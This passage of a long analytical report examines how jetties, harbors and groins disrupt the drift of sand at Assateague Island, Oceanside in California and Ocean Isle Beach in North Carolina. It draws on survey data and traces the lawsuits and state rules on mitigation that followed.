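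Choosing where to release the sand has been harder. The U.S. Army Engineer Research and Development Center's *Baltimore District Assateague Bypass Initiative* (2012) described the effects of the placements as "not readily apparent". A consultant's report had found that the drift divided about 4.3 miles south of the jetty, so sand released north of that point might return toward the inlet. The Corps moved some placements south of it, but the longer trips meant less sand in the same time and a higher cost per cubic yard.

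Laczo and colleagues considered several ways to check where the sand was going, including tracer sand, drifting ping-pong balls and a test deposit of 100,000 cubic yards. The Corps tried none of them because of timing, money and doubts about whether the results would justify the expense.

The yearly volume has also fallen short of its target. In 2006, Buttolph and colleagues gave a nominal 180,000 cubic yards a year, and in 2013, Laczo and colleagues gave about 150,000. According to Corps records, the volume averaged about 132,000 from 2009 to 2013, or 70 percent of the target. The 2020 assessment attributes shortfalls to funding. Maryland Coast Dispatch reported that the project received $1.72 million in federal money for one year, in about 2007, or roughly $11 a cubic yard if the Corps moved 150,000.

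### What the surveys found

The most recent full sediment budget covers fall 2008 to fall 2013. To prepare it, Smith, Reed and Delwiche (2016), in *The Atlantic Coast of Maryland, Sediment Budget Update*, compared sonar surveys of the inlet and measurements along 29 lines across Assateague's beach. Their results for the area around the inlet, in cubic yards over the five years, were:

| Area | Sand dredged | Measured change | Change with dredged sand added back |
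|---|---|---|---|
| Ebb shoal | 412,100 | −247,500 | +164,500 |
| Inlet and flood shoal | 273,200 | −138,000 | +135,500 |
| Between ebb shoal and island | 0 | −83,000 | −83,000 |
| Northern tip of Assateague | 0 | +556,000 | +556,000 |
| Total | 685,300 | +87,500 | +773,000 |

Dredgers took about two and a half times as much sand from the ebb shoal as arrived there, so the shoal shrank. This fits Laczo and colleagues' report that the dredged areas were refilling more slowly than predicted. The 2020 Corps assessment nevertheless describes the shoal as continuously growing and reports that the system gained 772,900 cubic yards "even after accounting for sand being dredged". That total adds the dredged sand back in, and most of it lies on Assateague's northern tip.

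Smith and colleagues estimate that 183,000 cubic yards of sand a year left Ocean City's beach for the inlet and about 140,000 reached Assateague naturally. About 111,000 of the 140,000 stayed at the northern tip, so less than 30,000 a year continued to the rest of the island. The shore farther south was therefore short by about 154,000 cubic yards a year compared with the flow leaving Ocean City. The Corps delivered 132,000 by bypassing, which covered most of that gap.

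Even so, most of the island lost sand. In the budget, 496,400 cubic yards of sand leave the southern end of the surveyed shore each year, which implies a net loss of about 335,000 cubic yards a year south of the tip. Over five years that is 1.7 million cubic yards, nearly as much as the Corps had delivered in 2002. Restoring the whole flow of sand from Ocean City would not have offset this loss.

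The outflow is much less certain than the dredging records. Nobody measured it directly, and Smith and colleagues had no data on overwash, the sand that storm waves carry over the beach into the island's interior. Some of the "lost" sand may still be on Assateague. The period also includes Hurricane Sandy. Smith and colleagues suggest that the outflow was higher than in earlier years because the ebb shoal was growing, but by their own figures its growth slowed from 142,700 cubic yards a year in 2004–2008 to 32,900. They recommended more study of the erosion at the southern end, which may have causes other than the inlet.

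The surveys therefore suggest that bypassing slowed the island's loss of sand without stopping it. That could still count as success for the Park Service, which wants the island to keep changing naturally and has not tried to hold the shoreline in place.

### An emergency dune that harmed the plovers

An emergency repair made before the restoration left the island too stable. After two storms washed over the northern end in January and February 1998, the Corps and its partners built a ridge of sand about 3.3 meters high to prevent a breach. *Restoration of overwash processes creates piping plover habitat on a barrier island* (Schupp, Winn and colleagues, 2013) reports that the ridge blocked nearly all overwash and windblown sand. Grasses and shrubs spread over the bare ground where plovers feed, and the birds raised fewer chicks.

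Workers later cut notches through the ridge to let waves in again. The new sand deposits improved the habitat and made the island more stable. By 2010 plovers were raising 1.2 chicks per breeding pair, still below the project's target, and the area of sparse vegetation had shrunk by 1.7 percent. Schupp and colleagues warned that the ridge might need further changes.

### An inlet that keeps filling

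Sand continues to collect in the boat channels as well. In 2023 the Corps dropped a navigation project priced at more than $16 million because its designs did little to reduce the need for dredging (Chavez, 2023, *Corps committed to inlet still but needs new answer*). That September the county commissioners approved a request for the Corps to update the 1998 study (Andersen, 2023, *Shoaling, environment and navigation focus of study*). Boats were still running aground in July 2026 (Evangelista, *Ocean City Inlet dredging expected to improve navigation before tournament season*).

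Weather limits how much the Corps can do about it. According to the 2020 assessment, winter seas make dredging off Ocean City more dangerous and more expensive. The problem is probably at least as serious for a small ship releasing sand close to the surf.

Recent sand deliveries to Assateague have been small. The Corps planned to dredge about 15,000 cubic yards in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to begin Ocean City dredging*). It placed 25,470 off the island and planned about 5,000 more from late July (Durakovic, 2026, *Ocean City Inlet ready for round two of dredging*). The amount placed and the additional amount planned come to 16 percent of the yearly target, though a fall round would raise the total. The authorization for bypassing expires around 2029, but the jetties will keep diverting sand as long as they stand.

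Ocean City's own beach is due to receive up to 1.25 million cubic yards of sand in 2026 and 2027, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). Some of it will drift south into the inlet, where the Corps can dredge it again for Assateague.

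## Oceanside, where the government admitted fault in 1953 and the beach kept shrinking

Oceanside, California, has 3.7 miles of coast just south of Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base. In 1942 the federal government built a harbor at the base, and its jetties blocked sand that had been drifting south to the city. The government accepted responsibility for the erosion in 1953 but did not publish a draft plan to repair the damage until June 2026. Congress has not yet authorized or funded the work. Oceanside has been planning its own structures to hold sand, and cities farther south have objected that these could erode their beaches.

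### A wartime harbor

The Marine Corps needed a harbor to train for amphibious landings. It built a small boat basin in a lagoon between the Santa Margarita and San Luis Rey rivers, with four jetties that it later extended, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Intent To Prepare an Environmental Impact Statement* (2016). The government added a small-craft harbor in 1963, according to *More Groaning Over Groins* (2022), a statement by the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group that represents surfers and other beach users.

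The Army Corps dredges the harbor entrance to keep it deep enough for boats, so depth is the measure that matters there. Sand moving south collects on the base's beach, in the entrance and just beyond the south jetty, while the beaches farther south erode.

The harbor is only one cause of the erosion. Dams on both rivers hold back sand that floods once carried to the coast, and miners have taken more from the riverbeds. Surfrider cites a regional study that found locally severe erosion in 1929, 1940 and 1941, before the harbor existed. The beach was about 90 meters wide in the 1880s, and floods in 1889, 1891 and 1916 widened it further before Oceanside put up a pier, parking lots and houses in front of the sea cliff in 1927. Some of that beach would probably have disappeared even without the harbor, so 1942 is a better baseline than the wide beach of earlier decades.

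### What the city lost

In its studies, the Corps estimates that the harbor has deprived Oceanside's beaches of 1.4 to 1.6 million cubic yards of sand since 1942, and that parts of the shore have retreated by as much as 6.6 feet a year. Layne (2026) reports both figures in *Feds Will Finally Help Oceanside 73 Years After Admitting Fault*, an article for the news site Voice of San Diego. In its 2016 notice, the Corps put the average retreat at 3.5 feet a year from 1940 to 1999, or about 207 feet in total.

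The volume and the average retreat are hard to reconcile. Tanski's rule of thumb converts 1.5 million cubic yards of sand to about 1.5 million square feet of beach. At 207 feet wide, that beach would be 1.4 miles long, well under half of the city's coast. Either the retreat was concentrated on a short stretch or the two estimates measure different things. The rule comes from Long Island, so it is only a rough guide here.

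"Two-thirds of our beaches don't have dry sand at any tide," Deputy Mayor Ryan Keim said in KPBS's *Oceanside sand retention project goes to council* (2024). Residents have mostly reported flooding and damage to the rock walls that protect their property.

Harbor dredging returned 179,000 to 275,000 cubic yards of sand a year between 2004 and 2016, according to the California Water Boards, around ten times the average net loss of less than 20,000 a year. But most of the sand goes to the northern end of the city. *Studies challenge established views on sand migration along San Diego County coast* (2023) describes a wide beach as far as the pier and, starting a few blocks beyond it, about two miles of barren shore down to the Carlsbad border. Some sand also appears to move back toward the harbor, since one option the city later studied was a longer groin at the San Luis Rey River to catch it.

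The Corps built a permanent bypassing system in the late 1980s but soon shut it down because of mechanical problems and high costs, according to Silverstein's *RE:BEACH Oceanside, First Impressions* (2023).

### Seventy-three years to a draft plan

Oceanside's staff wrote in 2021 that in 1953 the federal government had "acknowledged sole responsibility" for the erosion. Their report is attached to Barberio and Lancaster (2021), *Status of City of Oceanside's Beach Sand Replenishment and Retention Device Project*, a memo by two Carlsbad officials. The Corps has been more cautious since 1953. In a 1974 position paper it only tentatively named the harbor as the primary cause, and in a 2016 notice it also blamed dams, storms and sand mining.

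Congress nevertheless treated the damage as a federal responsibility. In the *Water Resources Development Act of 2000*, it told the Corps to study, at federal expense, how to make up for the harbor's effects and restore the beaches to their condition before 1942. The law allowed 32 months for the study. In 2007 Congress extended this to 44 months but still counted from December 2000, so the new deadline had already passed three years earlier.

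The Corps announced the study in 2002 and again in 2016, when it expected to publish a draft by the end of the year. By 2019 it had abandoned the work, according to *After 26 Years, Rep. Mike Levin and Army Corps Secure Federal Plan* (2026), from the office of the congressman who represents Oceanside. Levin then got provisions into two laws requiring the Corps to finish the study quickly, and helped secure $1.8 million for it in 2022 and $2.27 million in 2025. His office has an obvious interest in saying the project was abandoned before he arrived, but the long gap supports its account. The funding was also small, totaling about half of what the government is spending to dredge the harbor in 2026.

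The draft proposes a nourishment project in which the Corps would dredge sand from the seabed, place 1 million cubic yards on the beach, and repeat this every ten years. The City of Oceanside's *Federal Government Moves Forward with Plan to Restore Oceanside's Beaches* (2026) gives a total of 4 million cubic yards over 40 years. The first round would replace roughly two-thirds of the estimated loss, and later rounds would make up for continuing erosion. The goal is a beach at least 85 feet wide from the harbor to Buena Vista Lagoon, at the Carlsbad border. This minimum is far narrower than the beach's average width in the 1880s, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

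The study had to identify the cheapest adequate repair. Wilson (2024) reports in *Corps hosts public meeting for shoreline mitigation study* that by September 2024 the Corps had ruled out seawalls, offshore reefs and changes to the harbor. That left nourishment with or without groins, and Levin later got Congress to direct the Corps to avoid hard structures. The jetties would therefore remain, and the beach would still need more sand after the 40 years.

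A Corps spokesman told Layne that the initial construction cost would be $243.54 million. If that pays for only the first million cubic yards, it comes to $244 a cubic yard, about 20 times the per-yard cost of this year's harbor dredging. Spread over all 4 million cubic yards, it would be $61 a yard, so the estimate may include later rounds.

The final report is due in September 2027, after which Congress would have to authorize construction and then fund it. The city has told residents that it will not have to pay anything. Levin, who is less sure, told Layne that he would ask for full federal funding but that the Corps would very likely want the city to pay a share. Jayme Timberlake, Oceanside's coastal zone administrator, said the sand could take another couple of decades to arrive.

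### Did accepting the whole cost delay the repair?

Timberlake thinks the admission of fault had a perverse result. San Clemente asked the Corps for help, as did Encinitas and Solana Beach, which share a project, and all three cities agreed to pay 35 percent of the cost. Congress has approved sand deliveries to them every seven to ten years for 50 years. The federal government was responsible for the full cost of Oceanside's study because it had accepted the blame, and Oceanside is still waiting.

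A plausible reason for this is that a 35 percent local contribution to a $100 million project saves the federal government $35 million, which Congress can spend elsewhere. Funding a city with a stronger claim to compensation can therefore look like a worse use of the budget.

Corps spokesman Shawn Davis told Layne that a study needs both authorization and funding, and that gaps in funding had delayed this one. His explanation is compatible with Timberlake's because it doesn't address why Congress paid for the other projects first.

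The history of those projects only partly supports her. Yee (2016) reported that Encinitas and Solana Beach already had an approved study but were also waiting for federal money. Their first round of work finished in 2024, so offering to pay a share did not get them sand quickly. They and San Clemente also had other arguments for funding. *After 26 years, a plan to bring Oceanside's beaches back* (Levin, 2026) mentions the deadly risk of collapsing bluffs in Encinitas and a railway along the shore in San Clemente.

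Oceanside's study also resumed although who paid for it had not changed. The $1.8 million came from the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law, which also provided more than $30 million for Encinitas and Solana Beach. This suggests new federal money and a persistent member of Congress mattered at least as much as the cost share. Full federal responsibility probably made Oceanside easier to postpone, but two other projects are too few to show that it was the main reason.

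Oceanside lacked a commitment it could rely on. The 2000 law ordered a study but left the funding to later budgets. At West Hampton Dunes, by contrast, the 1994 settlement committed the governments to maintaining the beach for 30 years.

### Four groins and three objections

In 2019 Oceanside's council told its staff to look for a solution that did not depend on the Corps. The city hired the engineering firm GHD, which compared nourishment, groins, a longer groin at the river mouth and artificial reefs. GHD ranked groins highest. It suggested starting with four 600-foot groins, spaced 1,000 feet apart, and filling the spaces between them with 300,000 cubic yards of sand. The groins would roughly halve the sand needed later.

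GHD's scoring included harm to beaches downdrift, along with cost, surfing and appearance. But according to Barberio and Lancaster, neither GHD nor Oceanside consulted the staff of Carlsbad, which begins where Oceanside's beach ends. Oceanside's council approved the plan 4 to 1 in August 2021. Mayor Esther Sanchez voted against it because she doubted that the California Coastal Commission, which regulates building on the shore, would permit a project that interfered with the flow of sand. Surfrider reports that the commission had not permitted a new groin since 1998.

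In January 2022, Carlsbad's council voted unanimously to oppose Oceanside's groins, and Del Mar and Solana Beach passed similar resolutions the next month. "I can see this ripple effect all the way down the coast," said Carlsbad councilman Peder Norby. These cities were making the same complaint Oceanside had made for decades about a structure that kept sand from reaching it.

How much sand they stood to lose is uncertain. Engineers had long treated the coast from Dana Point to La Jolla as one littoral cell, in which sand trapped at Oceanside would be missing from every beach to the south. *Studies challenge established views on sand migration along San Diego County coast* describes research that found Oceanside and Carlsbad are fairly isolated from each other, and that large southward movements of sand happen in episodes, especially during storms. If so, groins would affect Carlsbad less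 in calm periods, and the effect would be harder to detect because much of the loss would be sand that failed to arrive after a few big storms. Carlsbad still has reason for concern, because it is also downdrift of the harbor and the Corps included its northern beaches in the Oceanside study.

### From groins to a reef

Oceanside dropped the groins and hired Timberlake to lead a new effort. In 2023 it held a design competition called RE:BEACH, with representatives of the southern cities on the jury. International Coastal Management, an Australian firm, won, and the council unanimously approved its design in January 2024, according to DredgeWire's *Oceanside approves plan to build artificial headlands* (2024).

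The design, nicknamed "living speed bumps", has two artificial headlands, rounded platforms edged with rock that would stick out from the back of the beach. Each would be about 150 feet long and wide in the version the council approved. City of Oceanside's *Location Approved for RE:BEACH Oceanside Pilot Project* (2024) places them at Tyson Street Park and Wisconsin Avenue, south of the pier. An artificial reef between them, about 900 feet offshore, would calm the waves so that sand would settle in a bulge on the beach. The project would also add about 900,000 cubic yards of sand.

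Carolyn Krammer, a longtime resident and beach advocate, told the council that this was "nothing more than a groin project with a different name". She has a point about the physics, because the reef would work much like a breakwater. By the North Carolina panel's account, it would still cause erosion downdrift, but the erosion would be more spread out and harder to see.

The design's supporters reply that it would slow the drift of sand without stopping it. *Oceanside Sand Nourishment and Retention Project* (2025), a letter from the California Department of Fish and Wildlife to the city, describes headlands that would "reduce, but not eliminate" the drift. A partial reduction can still harm the next beach while the beach behind the reef grows, though the imported sand would help.

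Whether Carlsbad would be worse off also depends on what the project is compared with. Imported sand that escapes past the headlands could give Carlsbad more than it receives now. But if Oceanside placed the same sand without building a reef, more of it would probably drift south. Oceanside hopes RE:BEACH will also keep the Corps's sand on its beaches for longer, and some of that sand would otherwise have gone to Carlsbad.

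An advocacy group's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that Oceanside officials have repeatedly promised not to approve a pilot that harms cities downdrift. Someone would have to define harm in advance to enforce that promise. In a letter, the state wildlife department asked the city for numerical performance targets, a monitoring plan and criteria for removing the reef. The letter did not include a request to set aside money for removal, which North Carolina requires for terminal groins.

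### What the laboratory could test

Engineers first tested more than 45 reef shapes in over 900 computer simulations. They wanted a design that would hold sand while limiting the effect downdrift, according to the City of Oceanside's *City Conducts Physical Wave Modeling at Lab for RE:BEACH Oceanside Pilot Project* (2026). Early in 2026 they built a 1:35 scale model of the shore in a wave basin at Oregon State University. They planned to measure waves and currents without the structures, then add the reef and headlands and test several versions of the reef, including how each one moved sand.

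The basin is 160 feet by 87 feet, which at that scale represents about 5,600 by 3,000 feet. The modeled coast runs from Seagaze Drive to Wisconsin Avenue. Carlsbad, the next city, is well outside that stretch, so the laboratory tests could show how sand moves around the reef but could not directly measure erosion in Carlsbad. Estimates for the city have to come from computer models, which the engineers are improving with the laboratory measurements.

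The university's final report was due in June 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Saving Oceanside's Sand* (2026). Neither the city's announcement nor GHD's *Pioneering multi-purpose reef for California's eroded coastline* gives any test results, though GHD's article describes the tests as a way to validate the design. Both also omit the most important number for the neighbors, which is how much less sand would reach Carlsbad each year.

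GHD says that neighboring communities have moved from opposition to support or neutrality. The firm is working for Oceanside, but other evidence also suggests that relations have improved. DredgeWire's *Oceanside project to represent region's beach restoration efforts* reports that the regional planning agency, SANDAG, has adopted RE:BEACH as its pilot project and will help identify its effects and ways to offset them. Timberlake has also briefed Carlsbad's beach commission, according to a City of Carlsbad agenda. Surfrider, which opposed the groins, praised the city for changing course and said in *RE:BEACH Oceanside Pilot Project Siting Analysis and Recommendation* (2024) that it was waiting for more modeling.

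*Oceanside's sand project enters testing phase* (Puterski, 2026) reports that the city wants to repeat the design all the way to the Carlsbad border if the pilot succeeds. The last structure would then be much closer to Carlsbad's beaches, and a pilot two miles away may reveal little about the damage that structure could do there.

Construction could start in 2028 if the city gets the permits and the money. The estimated cost was $30 million to $50 million in 2024 and is now more than $60 million. Oceanside asked the Corps to help pay, and the Corps refused. This may be because the Corps was instructed to find the cheapest repair and had already rejected offshore reefs in its own study.

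### Two dredgings in 2026

For now, Oceanside depends on sand from the harbor. The Corps placed 320,000 cubic yards on the city's beaches in the spring of 2026, after sand buildup in the harbor entrance caused two boats to capsize and another to run aground. It added about 395,000 more in September, according to Dredging Today's *Oceanside Harbor dredging wraps up Army Corps USACE* (2026). The year's total is nearly half of the city's estimated loss since 1942, but much of the sand may not stay on the beaches.

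The September work tested dredging in the fall instead of the spring. DredgeWire's *Oceanside to test out fall schedule for sand dredging* reports that supporters argued this would let the Corps place sand farther south, where the beaches need it most, while other residents feared that winter storms would wash it away. Crews first worked south toward Tyson Street Park, roughly where a 2017 placement had ended. On September 21, six days after they started, California's governor declared a state of emergency over the developing El Niño, according to BEACON, a coastal agency. Past El Niños have worsened Oceanside's erosion, so the new sand is at greater risk of eroding in its first winter.

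## Ocean Isle Beach and North Carolina's rules for terminal groins

North Carolina law requires the kind of monitoring and removal plan that California officials requested for Oceanside's reef. The state bans permanent structures on its ocean shore but allows a few terminal groins. A town that wants one must decide in advance how it will detect damage to the neighboring shore, what it will do about it and how it will pay. Ocean Isle Beach finished a groin under these rules in April 2022. By May 2024, the shoreline just east of the groin had retreated past the line that requires the town to act.

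### The ban and its exception

Since 1985, North Carolina's policy has been to move threatened buildings or add sand rather than build walls. In 2003 its legislature, the General Assembly, turned that preference into a ban. The current text is the North Carolina General Assembly's *Limitations on erosion control structures*, section 113A-115.1 of the state's General Statutes. It forbids permanent breakwaters, groins, jetties, revetments and seawalls on the ocean shore, and the only temporary barriers it allows are sandbags. Some older structures are exempt. Since 2011 the law has also allowed terminal groins, if the applicant does the following:

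1. Show that erosion threatens buildings or infrastructure, and complete an environmental impact statement.
2. List the property owners and local governments that the groin may affect, and prove that they have received notice.
3. Fill the beach behind the groin with sand during construction, and design the groin so that some drifting sand can pass around, over or through it.
4. Write an inlet management plan that describes the monitoring, defines a baseline and sets thresholds for when the applicant must mitigate the damage, for example by adding sand.
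5. Commit to those mitigation measures, and to modifying or removing the groin if they fail.
6. Prove that it can pay for maintenance, monitoring, mitigation and removal.

The Coastal Resources Commission must then grant the permit if it also finds that the groin will not significantly harm private property or the public beach.

The thresholds are meant to prevent disputes over who is responsible for erosion, like the one Westhampton's homeowners spent 12 years litigating. Under North Carolina's law, the plan sets out before construction how much damage is acceptable, and a surveyor can check whether the damage has exceeded that limit. This works only if the threshold is in the right place and somebody checks it often enough.

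### What legislators changed after 2011

The exception began as a pilot program. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2011-387* (2011) limited it to four groins because their costs and benefits were uncertain, and acknowledged that the groins might increase erosion downdrift. Legislators have since loosened its terms.

| Subject | 2011 law | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Four | Seven, with two reserved for New River and Bogue inlets |
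| Need | "Imminently threatened" structures, and no practical alternative such as moving them | Threatened structures |
| Costs the applicant must be able to cover | Maintenance, monitoring, mitigation, removal and restoration of damaged property | The same, without restoration |
| Proof of ability to pay | Bond, insurance, escrow or similar | Also a local government's power to tax |
| Deciding whether harm is significant | Commission considers mitigation | Commission also considers the groin's benefits |
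| Limits on monitoring and mitigation | None stated | Costs may not outweigh benefits, and the plan may ignore sea level rise |
| Reports to legislators | Every year | Every five years |

Neighbors lost the most when legislators repealed the restoration requirement in August 2013. Before that, an applicant had to show it could pay to restore public or private property that its groin damaged. An applicant now has to fund measures to limit the damage, but not to restore property already lost. This section of the law doesn't stop an owner from suing, but the town no longer has to guarantee money for such a claim.

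No town has built a groin under the stronger rule. The North Carolina Division of Coastal Management's *Report on the Implementation of Terminal Groin Legislation* (2024) lists two completed groins. Bald Head Island applied for its state permit in 2014, and Ocean Isle Beach received its own in 2016. It is therefore unclear whether the restoration requirement was workable, or whether any bank or insurer would have backed such an open-ended promise.

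The commission can now count a gain for one group of owners in a groin's favor when it decides whether another group's loss is significant, even though the owners who gain pay nothing to those who lose.

The cost limit is hard to apply in advance because the value of monitoring depends on damage that has not happened yet. The limit could also leave cheap land with little protection, since sand for the beach might cost more than the lots behind it. Ignoring sea level rise is harder to defend. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel cites a projection that the sea along the state's coast will be a foot higher in 2050 than in 2000. A plan that leaves this out will probably underestimate both future erosion and the cost of dealing with it.

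Another exception, which has none of these safeguards, lets the owner of certain old fields of sand-filled fabric tubes replace them with rock groins or breakwaters. The law does not count the replacements as terminal groins, so they need no thresholds or proof of funding. The exception appears to cover the tubes on Bald Head Island's South Beach.

### The federal review and the Audubon lawsuit

Ocean Isle Beach is a south-facing barrier island 5.6 miles long, with Shallotte Inlet at its eastern end. Erosion there has destroyed five houses and about 560 feet of streets. The Army Corps of Engineers left the eastern tip out of its regular nourishment project because protecting it would have cost more than the property was worth. In 2007 the town spent $720,000 on sand for the area and concluded that nourishment alone was uneconomical.

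In 2012, the town applied to the Corps for a groin permit. The Corps compared the groin with four alternatives: continuing as before, giving up sandbags and retreating, adding more sand, and adding sand while moving the inlet's channel. It relied mainly on Delft3D, a computer model of waves, currents and sand movement. The model predicted that the beach east of the groin would lose sand for a year, then stabilize and begin to grow.

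The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service recommended that the Corps refuse the permit because the project could harm sea turtles, piping plovers, red knots (another shorebird) and seabeach amaranth. The Corps chose the groin anyway. It expected the project to need about 2.7 million cubic yards of sand over its life, compared with 3.2 million for the option that moved the channel. Less dredging would give habitats more time to recover. The Corps issued the permit in February 2017 with 56 conditions, including all those the wildlife agency had proposed. Coastal Review's *Corps OKs Ocean Isle's Terminal Groin Plan* (2017) put the cost at $5.7 million to build and $45.8 million over 30 years.

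The National Audubon Society, a conservation group, sued the Corps and the town. One of its main objections was that the Corps had used two different erosion rates. The model predicted that without a groin the area would lose 24,000 cubic yards a year, but the observed rate was 91,000. The Corps used the observed rate to estimate costs and the model's rate to forecast environmental effects.

A district court ruled against Audubon in 2019, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in March 2021. The appeals court noted that the Corps had treated every option the same way, so correcting the environmental forecasts would not have changed how the options ranked. Audubon also objected that the Corps had modeled the groin's environmental effects for only five years of a 30-year project. The court accepted the Corps's explanation that longer numerical forecasts would be speculative.

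The court was deciding whether the Corps had acted reasonably, and judges defer heavily to agencies on complex predictions. The court's point about ranking the options is fair if the model's errors were similar for each one. But the model captured only about a quarter of the observed erosion, so it was a poor guide to how much land the neighbors might lose.

### Where the town measures

The town monitors the two sides of the groin differently. Under its beach management plan, which Richardson (2025) sent to the commission in *Town of Ocean Isle Beach*, surveyors measure the ocean beach every spring and fall at 500-foot intervals from the groin to the western end of the island. They also survey about two miles of Holden Beach, across the inlet to the east. The baseline is a June 2022 survey, taken two months after crews finished the groin and its sand fill.

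The town surveys the shoreline between the groin and the inlet only once a year, in spring. It leaves those results out of its calculations of shoreline and volume change because the changes there are too "variable/erratic". Instead, it checks whether the shoreline there has crossed a threshold line.

The town calculates no sand loss for the shore that the groin is most likely to harm, so nobody can use its published totals to test whether sand kept on one side matches sand missing from the other. There is a reasonable case for leaving out this calculation, since a shoreline beside an inlet can move a long way naturally and a trend drawn from a few surveys might mean little. The town has surveyed most of the inlet shore since 2013, so it does have records of how that shore behaved before the groin.

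### The beach west of the groin

In 2022, crews placed about 273,000 cubic yards of sand beside the groin, and the Corps placed 484,000 more farther west as part of its regular nourishment. The beach therefore grew mostly because of the new sand. The groin was meant to make that sand last longer.

So far there is little sign that it has. Between June 2022 and November 2024, the eastern part of the Corps's project lost about 132,000 cubic yards a year. The town's engineers estimated that the remaining sand would keep the beach above its design size for another two years. That implies about 4.4 years between nourishments, only slightly longer than the previous interval of roughly four years.

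This may be too pessimistic. New fill usually spreads fastest at first, and the estimate starts about 1,200 feet west of the groin, so it leaves out the beach where the groin should help most. The engineers still expect erosion to slow.

### The shore east of the groin

Between October 2022 and July 2023, the seaward edge of the vegetation on the inlet side moved about 150 feet landward. The state's official long-term erosion rate there was 5 feet a year. During those nine months, the Corps also placed 72,000 cubic yards of sand from channel dredging on that shore. The state and the landowners agreed on these facts, which Goebel (2025) sets out in *Variance Requests by lot owners in the Pointe at OIB subdivision*, a memo by a lawyer for the state's environment department.

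That retreat did not trigger a repair. In January 2024 the North Carolina Division of Coastal Management told legislators that, according to the town's first annual monitoring report, nothing needed correcting. This is possible because the threshold applies to the edge of the wet sand rather than the vegetation, and the threshold may have been far enough inland to allow a lot of erosion.

The spring 2024 survey found that a 73-foot stretch of shoreline, about 280 feet east of the groin, was roughly 6 feet past the threshold. The shoreline in that area had moved 75 to 100 feet landward in a year. The town had also redrawn the threshold for that year's monitoring. Comparing the shoreline with the old threshold would show whether the change delayed the finding or brought it forward. The town may have had a good engineering reason to move the line, but neighbors have less protection if the threshold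 can move after construction.

WWAY's *Town of Ocean Isle Beach releases update on east end erosion* reports that the town has acknowledged exceeding a trigger point in its permit. The town said it must respond regardless of nearby development or underlying erosion, so the neighbors do not have to prove that the groin caused their losses. It was considering adding sand or adjusting the groin but had not decided.

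The statute sets no deadline for a response. In November 2025, 18 months after the survey, state staff wrote only that the town and its consultant were monitoring the erosion and "will need to respond".

### How much of the erosion did the groin cause?

The landowners blame the groin, but state staff think the inlet was the main influence. Staff also say the erosion became more evident after Hurricane Ian in 2022. The storm's immediate damage cannot explain the 150-foot retreat, because Ian struck on September 30 and the comparison starts on October 13. But the storm could have weakened the dunes and left them to erode over the winter.

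Dredging may also have contributed to the erosion. All the sand for the 2022 projects, about 757,000 cubic yards, came from Shallotte Inlet. The dredged area then regained about 319,000 cubic yards in two years, and some of that could have come from the eroding shore. More than a third of the dredged sand went to the fill that the law requires beside the groin to protect neighbors. The North Carolina Division of Coastal Management's *NC Terminal Groin Study* (2010) had already warned that shoreline measurements near groins also reflect nourishment and dredging.

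One erosion rate the landowners cite is for the wrong side of the groin. They cite a loss of 17.3 cubic yards per foot per year on "East Beach" and place their lots there, but in the town's plan, East Beach is the 8,000 feet of shore west of the groin, which the groin was built to protect. The rate is also consistent with that location, since over 8,000 feet it comes to about 138,000 cubic yards a year, close to the town's estimate for most of the same beach.

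The groin probably contributed to the retreat farther east, though how much is unknown. It holds sand that would otherwise have moved toward the lots, and the Corps had predicted some loss there. The shoreline was still retreating in the second year, so the prediction that it would recover after the first year was wrong, whatever caused the retreat. In 2025, the landowners reported that most of their lots had lost more than half their land to erosion.

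### Sandbags, removal and money

The eight lots are in a subdivision called The Pointe. The developer recorded its plan in April 2022, the same month crews finished the groin, and buyers bought at least four of the lots that summer. The law had required the town to notify affected owners when it applied for its permit years earlier, but it does not require anyone to warn later buyers. All eight lots are still empty, but houses, a road and utility lines are nearby.

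State rules allow sandbag walls up to 6 feet high and 20 feet wide to protect threatened roads and buildings, but not vacant lots. The landowners asked to build 708 feet of wall, 12 feet high and 40 feet wide, closer to the water. State staff supported the larger size because it might protect the road, but opposed the location because it would have left the public little beach to use. The commission granted variances in November 2025 and visited the site the following April (N.C. Coastal Resources Commission, 2026). Large sandbag walls may protect the road and houses for a while, but they can also shift some of the loss from landowners to people who use the beach.

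The landowners argue that the lasting solution is to let more sand through the groin or remove it. The groin's permit allows the state to order either one if the harm "outweigh[s] the protective value of the structure". That test favors the groin, because the appeals court counted 238 parcels at greatest risk on the island's east end, including 45 with homes, and the groin was built to protect much of that area. The statute, as written, is stricter. It requires a plan to modify or remove the groin if the damage cannot be mitigated, however valuable the groin is to people on the other side.

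The town can probably afford to add sand. Its beach fund held $9.4 million in April 2025 and was due to receive about $2.1 million over the next year. At the 2022 price of $15.61 a cubic yard, another 72,000 cubic yards would cost about $1.1 million, although a small job would probably cost more per yard. The fund also has to pay the town's share of regular nourishment, and future councils will decide how to divide it. A bond or escrow account could have reserved money for the inlet shore.

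### Towns that want more structures

The case for a groin is strongest where a town has tried adding sand and found that it was not enough. The Village of Bald Head Island (2023) reports that, according to annual surveys from 2000 to about 2013, added sand could not offset the erosion caused by a nearby shipping channel. The surveys also gave the village a long record from before it had a groin. By January 2024, the state had found no problem there that required enforcement.

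Bald Head's location helps because its groin catches sand that was heading for the channel, whereas Ocean Isle had building lots between the groin and the inlet. Bald Head still needs nourishment too. In 2023 the village planned to place another million cubic yards of sand in 2025 or 2026 and needed to expand its depleted sand source.

Most other communities that considered a terminal groin have decided against one. Holden Beach withdrew its proposal in 2018, the homeowners on Figure Eight Island turned to realigning their inlet instead, and Carteret County left a groin out of its permit application. The limit of seven permits has therefore not been the main obstacle. North Topsail Beach is still interested in a groin. *Residents voice support for North Topsail Beach's sand plan* (Talton, 2026) reports that owners of threatened property there want a 2,021-foot groin at New River Inlet, nearly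 twice as long as Ocean Isle's, along with a realigned channel and long-term nourishment.

Some coastal lawmakers want to allow seawalls or breakwaters as well as terminal groins, hoping they can prevent further damage, according to WSOC TV's *What it would mean to end the state’s decades-long sea walls ban* (2026). Senate Bill 1009 would repeal the ban, and the public radio station WFDD reported in June 2026 that the Senate was considering rolling it back. The commission declined to support repeal in August. At the time, its chair, Renee Cahoon, accused members who disputed the Science Panel's report of attempting a "political stand", according to Coastal Review. The ban was still in force at the beginning of September.

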